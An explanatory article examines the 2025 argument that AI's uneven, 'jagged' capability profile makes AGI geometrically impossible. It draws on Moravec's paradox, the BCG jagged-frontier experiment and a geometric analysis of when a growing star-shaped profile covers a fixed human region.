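# Could uneven capabilities make artificial general intelligence impossible?

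## What AGI and a capability profile are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. "General" distinguishes it from programs that do one job, such as a chess engine, which can beat every living player but do nothing else. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and people in the field disagree widely about when, or whether, anyone will. This is hard to judge partly because today's systems have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. The same model can solve problems that defeat most experts and then fail at something most people find easy. In late 2025 some critics argued that this unevenness makes AGI impossible, picturing AI as a spiky star that can never fill the circle of human ability.

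Researchers have not settled on one definition of AGI. According to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), the definitions all assume that an AGI would be highly capable across a wide range of tasks, as people are. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Other definitions require human-level performance on abilities that psychologists first listed to describe people, such as reasoning, memory and knowledge.

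Definitions of AGI also differ on whether physical tasks count. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner observed that the meaning of AGI had shifted over a few years from AI that can do everything a human can do to AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks. The second definition is much easier to meet, but the line between cognitive and physical tasks is unclear. Toner gave the example of an event planner, who does most of the job on a screen but would probably do it worse without ever walking through the venue. Any claim that AGI is near or impossible therefore depends on choices about whose ability is the standard, which tasks count and how many of them a system must be able to do.

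### The capability profile

A capability profile lists tasks or abilities and a system's level of performance on each. Comparing the system with people requires a human baseline, which could be average adults, experts, or the best person at each task. In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave what amounts to an early profile by estimating how the average computer of the day compared with a human being.

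| Task | Average computer of 1991, compared with a person |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About a million times more powerful |
| Playing chess | About equal |
| Proving theorems | About equal |
| Perceiving and moving in the real world | About a million times less capable |
| Common-sense knowledge | About a million times less capable |

These are rough guesses, and some rows have better support than others. For arithmetic, Moravec could compare people and computers fairly directly. In 1989 a new computer calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places, while the longest calculation by hand, which William Shanks finished in 1873 after several years, ran to 707 digits and was wrong after the 527th. For perception, Moravec had only an indirect comparison. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, and concluded that matching one retina would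 take a billion computations per second, the full power of a leading supercomputer. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand such machines.

In the first row, the computer is far above the human baseline, so arithmetic is a strong area. The last two rows are weak areas, and they set the computer's floor, which is the level of its weakest ability on a given list. A system has coverage if it performs at least at the human baseline on every task in the human domain, meaning everything people can do. A single weak row breaks coverage, however good the computer is at arithmetic. The choice of rows matters just as much, because without the last two, the computer of 1991 would have covered everything that remained.

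Moravec's rows have no common unit. Morris and colleagues provide one by counting how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread within a group) a model's score is from the human average. They give two examples for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, human entrants average 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. The model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

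Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 in mathematics and 75% on the puzzles, both above the human average. On these two tasks, the newer model meets the condition of coverage and the older one does not. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to judge any model. The result also depends heavily on the human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from contest entrants, a skilled group, while the puzzle baseline comes from people closer to the general public. A person one standard deviation above average on the puzzles scores 87%, so Gemini 3 Pro would still fall short of strong human solvers.

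Jaggedness is how much a system's performance, relative to people's, varies from task to task. Morris and colleagues summarize it as a single score, separate from the system's overall level. A system that is equally far below people at every task therefore has no jaggedness, while one that matches people on average can have a lot.

### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers noticed decades before today's chatbots that machines and people have difficulty with different tasks. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and other AI researchers made similar remarks in the 1980s. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

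It came from experience in robotics. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, and Moravec recalled the outcome as a shock. Programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely, performing much worse than a six-month-old child. The disparity lasted. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

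Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, humans and their ancestors have needed to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlook how difficult seeing is because everybody can do it. If he is right, much of the unevenness in the table comes from unevenness in the human abilities that AI is compared with.

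Moravec still expected machines to catch up. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is a flood that has covered the lowlands and reached the foothills. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century at the rate at the time. On this view, an uneven profile is just a stage on the way to machines matching people in all these abilities. The forecast depends on the premise that computers are universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all tasks, so that the water rises everywhere at once. The critics of 2025 started from much the same unevenness but rejected that premise.

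The paradox is weaker as a general law than its fame suggests. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for AI. Narayanan argues that AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and to tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will make people and machines look like opposites, whatever the pattern across all tasks. The paradox has also been a poor forecast. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when a method called deep learning sharply improved object recognition. The main ideas behind it predate *Mind Children*.

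Erdil (2024) presents a milder version in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claiming that how hard a task is for humans correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at picking out each cat in a photograph. Narayanan's point about sampling applies here too, since this version is also a claim about tasks in general. But his point doesn't affect individual cases, such as the roughly sixty-year gap between multiplication and recognizing cats, and a capability profile needs only such cases.

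### The jagged frontier

The word "jagged" came into use with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a comparable task unaided, to measure their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model in spring 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

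About half of the consultants were given 18 tasks that involved developing ideas for new products. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Their work was also better, by more than 40% in the 2023 working paper and by about 32% in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarizes the journal version.

The other half worked on a brand strategy case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. To solve it, the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Those without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the introduction. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the decisive point in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its answer.

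The team named the boundary between the two sorts of work the "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that look equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides, and users get no indication of which side a task is on. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton management professor who co-wrote the study, compared the frontier to an invisible wall in a 2023 post quoted by the trade site NAB Amplify. A sonnet and a poem of exactly fifty words might seem equally hard to write, but at the time they were on different sides.

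The experiment measured people working with AI rather than AI on its own. In the journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) define the frontier by whether assistance improves or worsens human performance. Because the team deliberately chose the failing case, the results don't show how much of a consultant's work lay beyond GPT-4. Later writers extended the term to the models' own abilities, the sense used in debates about AGI. Toner uses it that way and expects the unevenness to last, but stresses that AI could still become better than humans at most or all things in the long run. Mollick, in *The Shape of AI*, allows that very capable AI may never quite cover everything people do.

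### A strength and a weakness in autumn 2026

Examples of jaggedness go out of date quickly. Toner's talk cited 2024 models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The best-known example from the same period was a chatbot miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". In an interview with Mollick, published by the software company Sana Labs after AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad, the interviewer described that failure as recently fixed.

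Physics is now a strong area for AI models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) reports that experts reviewed six leading physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the problems in the corrected sets within four attempts. Few adults without physics training could get far with such problems, so the model's lead over the average adult is very large. The result applies to well-posed questions with definite answers, which are only part of what physicists work on.

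One weakness of current models is that they interpret maps and images inconsistently. *EarthRecord* (November 2026), a study of how AI agents trace changes in land through four decades of satellite imagery, asked each model 226 questions three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and right in some runs but wrong in others on the remaining 13. Across the six leading models, results were mixed in this way on 13.7% of the questions that involved mapping, compared with 4.6% of those a model could compute from recorded variables. These figures compare each model with itself, so they don't show how people would do on the same questions.

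The two studies also count success differently. In the physics figure, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The strictest count in *EarthRecord* requires all three runs to be right, which lowers the leading models' scores by 6.8 percentage points on mapping questions compared with a single run, but by only 2.4 on computed ones. A model's level on a task can therefore depend on whether the profile records what it can do at its best or what it does every time.

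## The argument that a spiky shape can never fill the human circle

The claim that AGI is "geometrically impossible" comes from an essay about three posts on the social network X. In late November 2025, the writer Tomas Pueyo posted a sketch of AI's progress in stages. A smooth blue circle represents everything people can do. AI starts as a small pink blob inside the circle, at a stage Pueyo labeled a fun toy, and grows as it begins to help with some tasks. Its edge is irregular, so it extends past the circle in some places while leaving other parts uncovered. The blob keeps growing, and in the last stage, labeled AGI, it covers the whole circle.

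The sketch went viral, and the mathematician Terence Tao called it an oversimplification, though a better one than a single line running from subhuman to superhuman. According to Mollick, the reasoning behind it is that human ability hardly changes while AI's grows fast, so even AI's weakest areas should eventually pass the human level. AI might always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that would hardly matter if it ran the machine better than any person could. In Pueyo's sketch, AI can stay jagged forever and still cover the full range of human abilities.

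Colin Fraser, a data scientist, replied with a drawing in which AI is a star. As AI improves, the star's points grow far beyond the human circle, but the gaps between them stay inside it. Toner had already said in October that the frontier might expand evenly, much as in Pueyo's sketch, or its spikes might just get spikier, as in Fraser's. Fraser also drew a version with human ability as a second star, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reprinted in *2025 LLM Year in Review*.

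Pueyo's and Fraser's drawings each illustrate a guess about how AI will develop. They have no units and don't plot test scores, so judging which guess is better requires other evidence.

### Romero's conclusion

Alberto Romero turned the drawings into an argument in *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By then AI models had passed the bar exam, which Romero attributes to their skill at finding and organizing legal text. They had also reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad. Developers can train models in mathematics with verifiable rewards, which a computer calculates by checking the answer. But the same models struggled with common-sense problems about physical objects when their training data contained nothing similar, and they did badly on the second and third versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Romero's rule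 of thumb is that improving AI's best abilities is trivial but improving its weakest ones is hard.

Romero writes that AGI might be "geometrically impossible" if AI develops like Fraser's star. The points could grow forever without turning the star into a circle, so AI would never reach some parts of the human domain.

Romero then rejects this picture as incorrect, or at least incomplete, arguing that people see their own intelligence as a complete circle because they define intelligence by what people can do. Romero describes two possible futures. In one, AI's weakest skills never reach the human level. In the other, AI's core skills grow until it covers everything people can do, which Romero expects to take years or decades, if it happens at all. Romero therefore states the argument for impossibility without endorsing it. Fraser did not make the argument either, since by Romero's account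 the drawings don't show either future.

An unsigned blog post, Overconfidence Effect's *Jagged intelligence*, comes closer to endorsing the conclusion. In the drawing with two stars, neither star contains the other, so the author argues that fast growth in one does not guarantee that it will ever cover the other. On this view, AI could become a hundred times more capable and transform the economy, and still be nowhere close to human intelligence. The author compares AI to airplanes, which fly faster than birds and carry passengers but have never built a nest. Saying that coverage is not guaranteed is still weaker than saying that it can never happen.

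### The premises

Since nobody in the exchange set the argument out in full, it helps to write down what it assumes.

| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Ability can be drawn as a shape, with a direction for each task and a distance from the center for the level of performance. | When does a growing, uneven shape cover a fixed region? Does the answer change when there are thousands of tasks? |
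| 2. AI's shape is uneven. | How far apart are AI's strong and weak areas when researchers measure them? |
| 3. Progress extends the strong areas and leaves some weak areas below the human level for good. | Why do capabilities grow unevenly, and what closes the gaps? Are weak areas improving? Can anyone prove that some gap must remain? |
| 4. The human domain is a fixed, full region. | Is human ability really a full circle, and does it stay the same over time? |
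| 5. AGI requires coverage of that region. | How much of what people can do must an AI match to count as AGI? |

The conclusion that AGI never arrives follows from the premises, but it depends almost entirely on the third and fifth. Let *a*ᵢ(*t*) be the level of the best AI on task *i* at time *t*, and let *h*ᵢ be the human baseline on that task. Coverage at time *t* means that *a*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *h*ᵢ for every task *i*. Premise 3 implies that for at least one task *k*, *a*ₖ(*t*) < *h*ₖ at all times. Coverage therefore fails at all times, and if AGI requires coverage, there is no AGI. This reasoning does not depend on the drawing of a star and a circle.

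Premise 3 could be loosened so that some gap always remains, but not always the same one. This makes no difference if the list of tasks is finite and fixed and the AI never gets worse at any of them. Gaps can then only close, so if there is always one left, some particular gap never closes. But if people keep taking up new tasks, AI could eventually close every individual gap and still always be behind on something recent. The word "fixed" in premise 4 rules out new tasks, even though allowing them would help the argument.

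Much of the evidence for premise 3 is that AI's odd failures have persisted so far. Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that AI's puzzling, unhumanlike failures have not gone away as the systems have progressed. This is true of the failures as a group, but many individual ones have gone away. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) replies to people who expect AI to get better only at what it already does well. AI could not write working code until 2021 and has written it autonomously only since 2025. It was unreliable at arithmetic in 2021 but was settling century-old mathematical conjectures by August 2026. One of Romero's own examples of a deep gap was already closing when he wrote. Pueyo's *AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the best scores on the second version of ARC-AGI rose from below 20% to 55% within about a year.

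These cases make premise 3 look doubtful as a general forecast, but they don't refute it, because a single lasting gap is enough for the argument. Past failures can't show that a gap will last forever, so a defender of the premise has to give a reason why some particular gap cannot close.

Maconochie's 2026 newsletter essay, *The Jagged Star*, argues that people smooth out their weaknesses because they suffer the consequences of their mistakes, and so either practice the task or learn to avoid it. When an AI system makes a mistake, training corrects a later version, but the system that made the mistake suffers no consequences. Maconochie concludes that nothing wears down the gaps in AI systems' abilities. He concedes that some of these gaps are on tasks that are easy to grade, where his account would predict strength. He also says that a system that did bear the consequences of its errors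 and was just as jagged would prove him wrong. His explanation depends on how developers build AI systems now, so it gives no reason to think that a differently designed system would have the same gaps.

Premise 5 faces a different kind of objection. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that strange errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If that is right, AI could keep a few gaps forever and still be generally intelligent.

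### Coverage and exact match

Romero conflates two claims. One is that some parts of the human domain will always be out of AI's reach, so AI will never cover all of it. The other is that "you can never force a star to become a circle", meaning that AI's profile will never equal the human one. An exact match is a much stricter condition than coverage, because AI would fail it by being better than people at something, as well as by being worse.

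Romero also applies the stricter condition in comments on Pueyo's sketch. Romero argues that the last stage shouldn't be called AGI, because AGI as normally defined would overlap almost completely with the human circle and go no further. By that definition, any jaggedness would prevent AGI, and AI would go straight from failing at silly tasks to doing things people can't imagine.

Forecasters made the same observation about "human-level AI" a decade earlier. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, explained that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and might seem "very super-human". Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, explained that this is because, if skills develop at different rates, the early ones will be far past the human level by the time the last one reaches it. A human-level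 AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than people at arithmetic. Shortly before Pueyo posted his sketch, the writer Calum Chace used the word "superintelligence" for AI that can do any cognitive task an adult can, and said it would be dramatically superhuman at chess, mental arithmetic and taking in text.

Morris and colleagues compared two Gemini models on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. A model that matched humans exactly would score zero standard deviations from the human average on both. Gemini 3 Pro's scores work out at 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so it covers the human average on both tests without matching it exactly. It closed the gap its predecessor had on the puzzles, but it also has a larger lead in mathematics than its predecessor did.

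The exact-match version of the argument is probably true, but it rules out only a moment of parity, when AI is as good as people at everything and better at nothing. That moment became unlikely once computers overtook people at arithmetic, unless someone deliberately holds a machine back. AI that skips parity could still do everything people do, and much of it far better, so this version is no reason to expect AI to stay limited.

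Definitions of AGI rarely require an exact match with human abilities. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* considers whether lasting spikiness would make it meaningless to say that AGI has arrived, and responds by defining AGI as the point where AI has no blatant deficiencies left, however large its strengths. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher bar. It defines "full" AGI as superhuman from the start, performing at or above the level of top experts on essentially all human cognitive tasks.

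AI Impacts also considered a looser meaning of "human-level", in which a machine competes with people overall by making up for missing skills with superhuman ones. An uneven machine could reach a kind of parity in this sense, but the sense is hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so if price were the measure, a microscope might count as superhuman.

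### Four senses of "impossible"

The coverage version is the one that would matter if it were true, and how much depends on what "impossible" means. Something is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself, like a four-sided triangle. AGI defined by coverage is not logically impossible, because a profile can have every entry at or above the human baseline without contradiction. The argument's premises do imply that AGI will never arrive, but this only means that the argument is valid, and someone who doubts a premise can reject the conclusion.

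Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature forbid it, as they forbid travel faster than light. Human brains already do everything in the human domain, so the laws of nature allow physical systems with these abilities. Whether a computer can have them all is a separate question, and drawing AI's capabilities as a star provides no evidence either way.

A more modest possibility is that AGI is impossible with present methods. More data and computing power would then keep improving today's kind of model without ever closing its last gaps. Romero suggests that made-up answers and unreliability may be intrinsic to current models, so that fixing them would take a substantial overhaul of the field's methods. The drawings could support at most this narrower claim, and only with evidence that the gaps stay open as models improve. Fraser's star is based on what working with language models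 was like in 2025, so it gives no information about systems that work differently.

Finally, AGI could be impossible in the practical sense that nobody ever builds it, even though someone could. AI Impacts discusses an AI that reproduces human behavior at a cost of ten billion dollars a year. If closing the last gap were that expensive, developers might leave it open indefinitely. Governments could also forbid the work. Anyone who argues this is predicting future costs and choices, which the drawings don't show.

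Mollick makes a weaker claim that avoids most of these difficulties. He writes that because the frontier is so jagged, very smart AIs might "never quite fully overlap with human tasks". His main example is memory. Unlike people, language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. Many companies are working on this, but it may be harder to solve than researchers expect. Without such memory, AI would struggle with many human tasks even if it was superhuman at others, and people and AI would do best by working together.

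Mollick claims only that AI "might" not cover the whole human circle, and he also expects AI companies to fix some weaknesses suddenly. Refuting him would require showing that coverage is certain to happen. The geometric argument is much easier to refute, because it is enough to show that coverage could happen.

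## When a growing uneven shape covers a fixed region

Unevenness alone cannot keep a growing shape from eventually covering a fixed region. This is a point of geometry and does not depend on evidence about real AI systems. Pueyo, Fraser and Romero drew or described such shapes without doing the short calculation that shows this.

### The coverage condition

In the drawings, each direction from the center stands for a task. Dividing AI's level *a*ᵢ(*t*) by the human level *h*ᵢ gives a ratio for that direction. A ratio of 0.5 means that AI gets half as far as people do, and a ratio of 2 means that it gets twice as far. AI has coverage when the smallest ratio is at least 1:

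min *a*ᵢ(*t*) / *h*ᵢ ≥ 1, taking the minimum over all tasks *i*

A ratio depends on the scale of measurement, and many tests have no natural zero, but changing the scale doesn't change whether AI is better or worse than people at a task.

Suppose that the list of tasks is finite and that AI keeps improving at every one of them without limit, however slowly. Then for each task there is a date after which AI is always at or above the human level. Because the list is finite, one of these dates is the latest, and after it AI is at or above the human level at every task. This is true even if AI improves a million times faster at some tasks than at others, although the date depends on the last task to reach that level.

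An AI that never gets worse at anything can therefore fail to cover a finite list of tasks only if its progress on some task stops or levels off without reaching the human level. An ability that levels off can still improve every year. If each year's gain is half of the previous one, for example, the ability can keep rising without ever passing 0.8.

### A five-pointed star

Fraser's drawing makes a good test case. A regular five-pointed star sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its tips on the circle. The parts of its outline closest to the center are the bottoms of the notches between the tips. For a star whose long lines are each one unit long, MathWorld's *Pentagram* gives the distance from the center as 0.5257 for the tips and 0.2008 for the bottoms of the notches, so the bottoms of the notches are 0.382 times as far from the center as the tips.

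If the whole star grows evenly while the circle stays the same size, the bottoms of the notches reach the circle when the star is 1 / 0.382 = 2.62 times its original size. The star then covers the entire circle, with its proportions unchanged. Romero is right that a star never turns into a circle by growing, but it can still grow large enough to cover one.

The star's area is a poor guide to whether it covers the circle. According to *Geometric Properties of Pentagrams*, a five-pointed star fills 35.7% of the circle around its tips. Since area grows with the square of size, a star enlarged 1.67 times has the same area as the original circle, but its notches reach only 0.64 of the way from the center to the circle's edge. By the time the star covers the whole circle, its area is 2.45 times the circle's.

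Even the share of the circle that the star covers can be misleading. At 2.44 times its original size, the star covers 99% of the circle's area, but its notches are still 7% short of the human level. Romero's essay in The Algorithmic Bridge describes a looser standard, under which one might speak of AGI once AI covers more than 90 to 95% of the circle. The star covers 95% when its notches are at 0.84. By that standard, AGI would have arrived even though AI was still 16% below people at its weakest tasks.

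Area also depends on the order of the tasks around the center, which is arbitrary. The star's ten corners can stand for scores on ten tasks, five at 1 and five at 0.382. Alternating high and low scores produces the star, which fills 36% of the circle. If the five high scores are next to each other instead, the same ten scores, joined by straight lines, enclose 50% of it. The AI's score on each task, including its lowest score of 0.382, is the same in both drawings.

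### Gaps that close and gaps that level off

Uniform enlargement is more favorable to AI than the future Romero had in mind, in which the star's tips grow much faster than the gaps between them. The table below uses invented growth rates to compare two versions of that future. In both, the tips start at the human level and double every year, while the gaps start at 0.382. In one version the gaps grow by 10% a year, and in the other they grow by half of the remaining distance to 0.8 each year.

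| Year | Tips | Gaps that grow 10% a year | Gaps that level off at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1.09 | 0.80 |

The gaps that grow steadily reach the human level after about 10.1 years, the solution of 0.382 × 1.1*ᵗ* = 1. The tips start 2.6 times as far out as the gaps, and by then they are about 1,100 times as far out. On this measure the shape becomes more jagged every year, both before and after it covers the circle, so growing jaggedness is no sign that coverage will fail.

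As Grace observed, the skills that develop early will be far past the human level by the time the last one reaches it. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, therefore calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator. Judging a system by its worst case is cautious in many fields, but someone who waited for AI's weakest ability to reach the human level before taking AI seriously would react very late.

The weak areas that level off never reach the human level, but for the first seven years they are ahead of the ones that do. In year 5, an area that levels off is at 0.79 and one that eventually reaches the human level is at 0.62, so an observer would probably mispredict which one will get there. A few years of rapid or slow improvement in a weak area therefore can't establish whether it will reach the human level. To tell the cases apart, one needs to know whether anything holds the ability below that level,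 such as a lack of suitable training data, and the geometry doesn't show this.

### Always some gap, or some gap always

Premise 3 of the argument requires a permanent gap. AI could have some gap at every date without any one gap being permanent, just as a hospital can have a doctor on duty at every hour of the year without any one doctor working all those hours.

Confusing the two claims is a mistake about the order of what logicians call quantifiers, the words "every" and "some":

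- For every date *t*, there is a task *i* with *a*ᵢ(*t*) < *h*ᵢ.
- There is a task *i* such that, for every date *t*, *a*ᵢ(*t*) < *h*ᵢ.

If there is a particular task that AI can never master, then there will always be some task it hasn't mastered. The reverse isn't true if the list of tasks is endless. Suppose AI masters task 1 in year 1, task 2 in year 2, and so on. It eventually masters every task, but at the end of any given year, infinitely many remain. If the list stops at task 1,000, AI finishes it in year 1,000.

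AI could still master an endless list of tasks in a finite time. Suppose it masters the first task after half a year, the second after three quarters of a year, the third after seven eighths, and so on, each time halving the time left in the year. By the end of the year it has mastered all of them. AI stays behind forever if the dates of mastery extend indefinitely into the future.

The economic model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) depends on this difference. Korinek and Suh treat human work as an infinite range of very small, "atomistic" tasks, ordered by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity is the amount of computation a machine needs to perform the task. As technology advances, machines can do every task below a rising threshold. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the threshold eventually passes it and machines can do all of them, even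 though there are infinitely many; otherwise, some tasks always remain.

Korinek and Suh defend the idea of a maximum by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity. They assume a maximum in two scenarios, one where full automation takes 20 years and one where it takes 5. Their "business-as-usual" scenario has no maximum, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. If that fraction were one half, less than 0.1% of the tasks would be left after ten periods, but some would always remain. AGI, which they define as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can, would therefore never arrive.

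The model assumes that the threshold keeps rising and that complexity is the only thing that stops a machine from doing a task. It leaves out the possibility that a task needs little computation but nobody knows how to automate it, so it isn't evidence that AI's real gaps will close. It does show that two economies can automate at a similar pace for years and still end up differently, depending on the hardest tasks in each.

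### Thousands of directions

The main objection in Tao's November 2025 post about Pueyo's sketch was that a drawing has two dimensions, while the space of cognitive tasks is extremely high-dimensional. A realistic list of tasks has thousands of entries, each a separate direction. AI tools can already outperform human experts in many directions with minimal supervision, but these directions are very sparse because of the "curse of dimensionality". This means that as dimensions are added, space becomes so vast that any modest number of regions fills almost none of it.

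Suppose that AI is strong in one direction and in every direction within 45 degrees of it. That range makes up 25% of all directions on a flat page, 15% in three dimensions, and about 0.7% in ten. A few spikes that nearly fill a drawing could therefore leave almost all of a high-dimensional space uncovered.

Tao's remark is about AI in 2025. It doesn't affect the proof that AI will eventually cover the whole list if every ability keeps growing, which works for a finite list of any length. But a longer list has more items that AI might still lack on a given date, and how much this matters depends on whether AI's abilities rise together.

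Suppose that for each task there is a 99% chance that AI will have reached the human level by a certain date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI has reached it on all of them is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of tasks. This is 37% for 100 tasks and 0.004% for 1,000. But all the tasks might instead depend on a single breakthrough, so that AI reaches the human level on every task or on none. The chance that it has reached that level on all of them is then 99%, however many tasks there are.

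We can therefore infer very little about the chance of covering a whole list from knowing that each task has a 99% chance of being covered. On a list of 100 tasks, the chance of covering them all could be zero, if exactly one gap were certain to remain and each task were equally likely to be that gap. The chance could also be somewhere between zero and 99%. If 1,000 tasks depend on ten separate abilities, each with a 99% chance of reaching the level its tasks require, the chance of covering the whole list is about 90%. Measuring how closely AI's scores on different tests rise and fall together can help narrow the range.

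Even if gaps are independent, the prospects for coverage are also better than the figure of 0.004% suggests. If the chance of a gap on each task falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of covering all 1,000 tasks rises from 0.004% to 90%. If the chance of a gap halved every year, this would take less than seven years. Under the same assumptions, a list ten times as long would delay reaching 90% by only about three years.

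### How to divide human ability into tasks

All these calculations start from a list of tasks, but human ability has no natural division into separate tasks. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, lists teaching as a single task of economists. Korinek and Suh split it into much smaller tasks, including recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and recognizing emotions on students' faces. This split replaces one direction in the drawing with many, and AI might be far ahead of people at preparing slides but behind them at recognizing emotions.

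Splitting a task can uncover a gap. Suppose AI performs one half of a job at 1.8 times the human level and the other half at 0.4 times. If the score for the whole job is the average of the two, it is 1.1, so AI covers the job. If the halves are listed separately, AI doesn't cover the second one. Splitting can't remove a gap under this scoring, because an average is never lower than its lowest number. A finer list can make coverage harder but never easier, and a critic could keep splitting tasks until a gap appeared.

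But performance on a whole job isn't always an average of performance on the steps that people take. An autopilot receives the plane's altitude as an electronic signal, so it can hold a steady height without being able to read a dial. A list of a pilot's steps would show a gap at dial reading, even though that gap wouldn't affect the flight. A very detailed list can therefore make AI look less capable than it is.

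The division also helps determine whether the list is endless. Economists often observe that innovation creates new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that, at the level of atomistic tasks, new jobs merely recombine old tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what output one wants from an AI model, writing instructions, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before such models existed. On this view, new jobs can keep appearing without end even if the list of basic tasks is fixed.

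An AI might perform every basic task well and still fail to combine them. Korinek and Suh partly allow for this, since their breakdown of teaching includes keeping track of the overall plan. But if every new combination counts as a separate task, the list of tasks is endless again. The claim that AI will always be behind on something new depends on counting tasks this way.

Listing the same ability several times causes a different problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) notes that even a large number of tasks can look different but test the same skills. Suppose an AI is at twice the human level in mathematics and half the human level in vision. With one test of each, its average is 1.25. With nine mathematics tests and one vision test, the average is 1.85, and with one mathematics test and nine vision tests, it is 0.65. The paper therefore recommends rating methods whose results don't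 change when redundant copies of a task are added.

The coverage condition meets this demand, because the lowest score stays at 0.5 whichever tests someone copies. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that such methods let evaluators include every test they have without first removing duplicates. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that if copies have no effect, evaluators lose a way to give important tasks more weight. Coverage has the same drawback in an extreme form, because a gap in a party trick breaks the condition just as a gap in reasoning does.

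### Coverage by several systems

Several AI systems can together cover a region that none of them covers alone. Suppose system A is at twice the human level in mathematics and half the human level in vision, and system B is the reverse. If each task goes to the better system, the pair is at twice the human level in both areas. A group can cover the whole region if, for each task, at least one member is at or above the human level.

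Tao similarly observed that in high-dimensional spaces, combining smaller, spikier sets often increases volume the most. The gain is largest when the members have "orthogonal" strengths, meaning strengths with little in common. Tao was thinking of human teams and people working with a variety of AI tools as much as of AI systems on their own.

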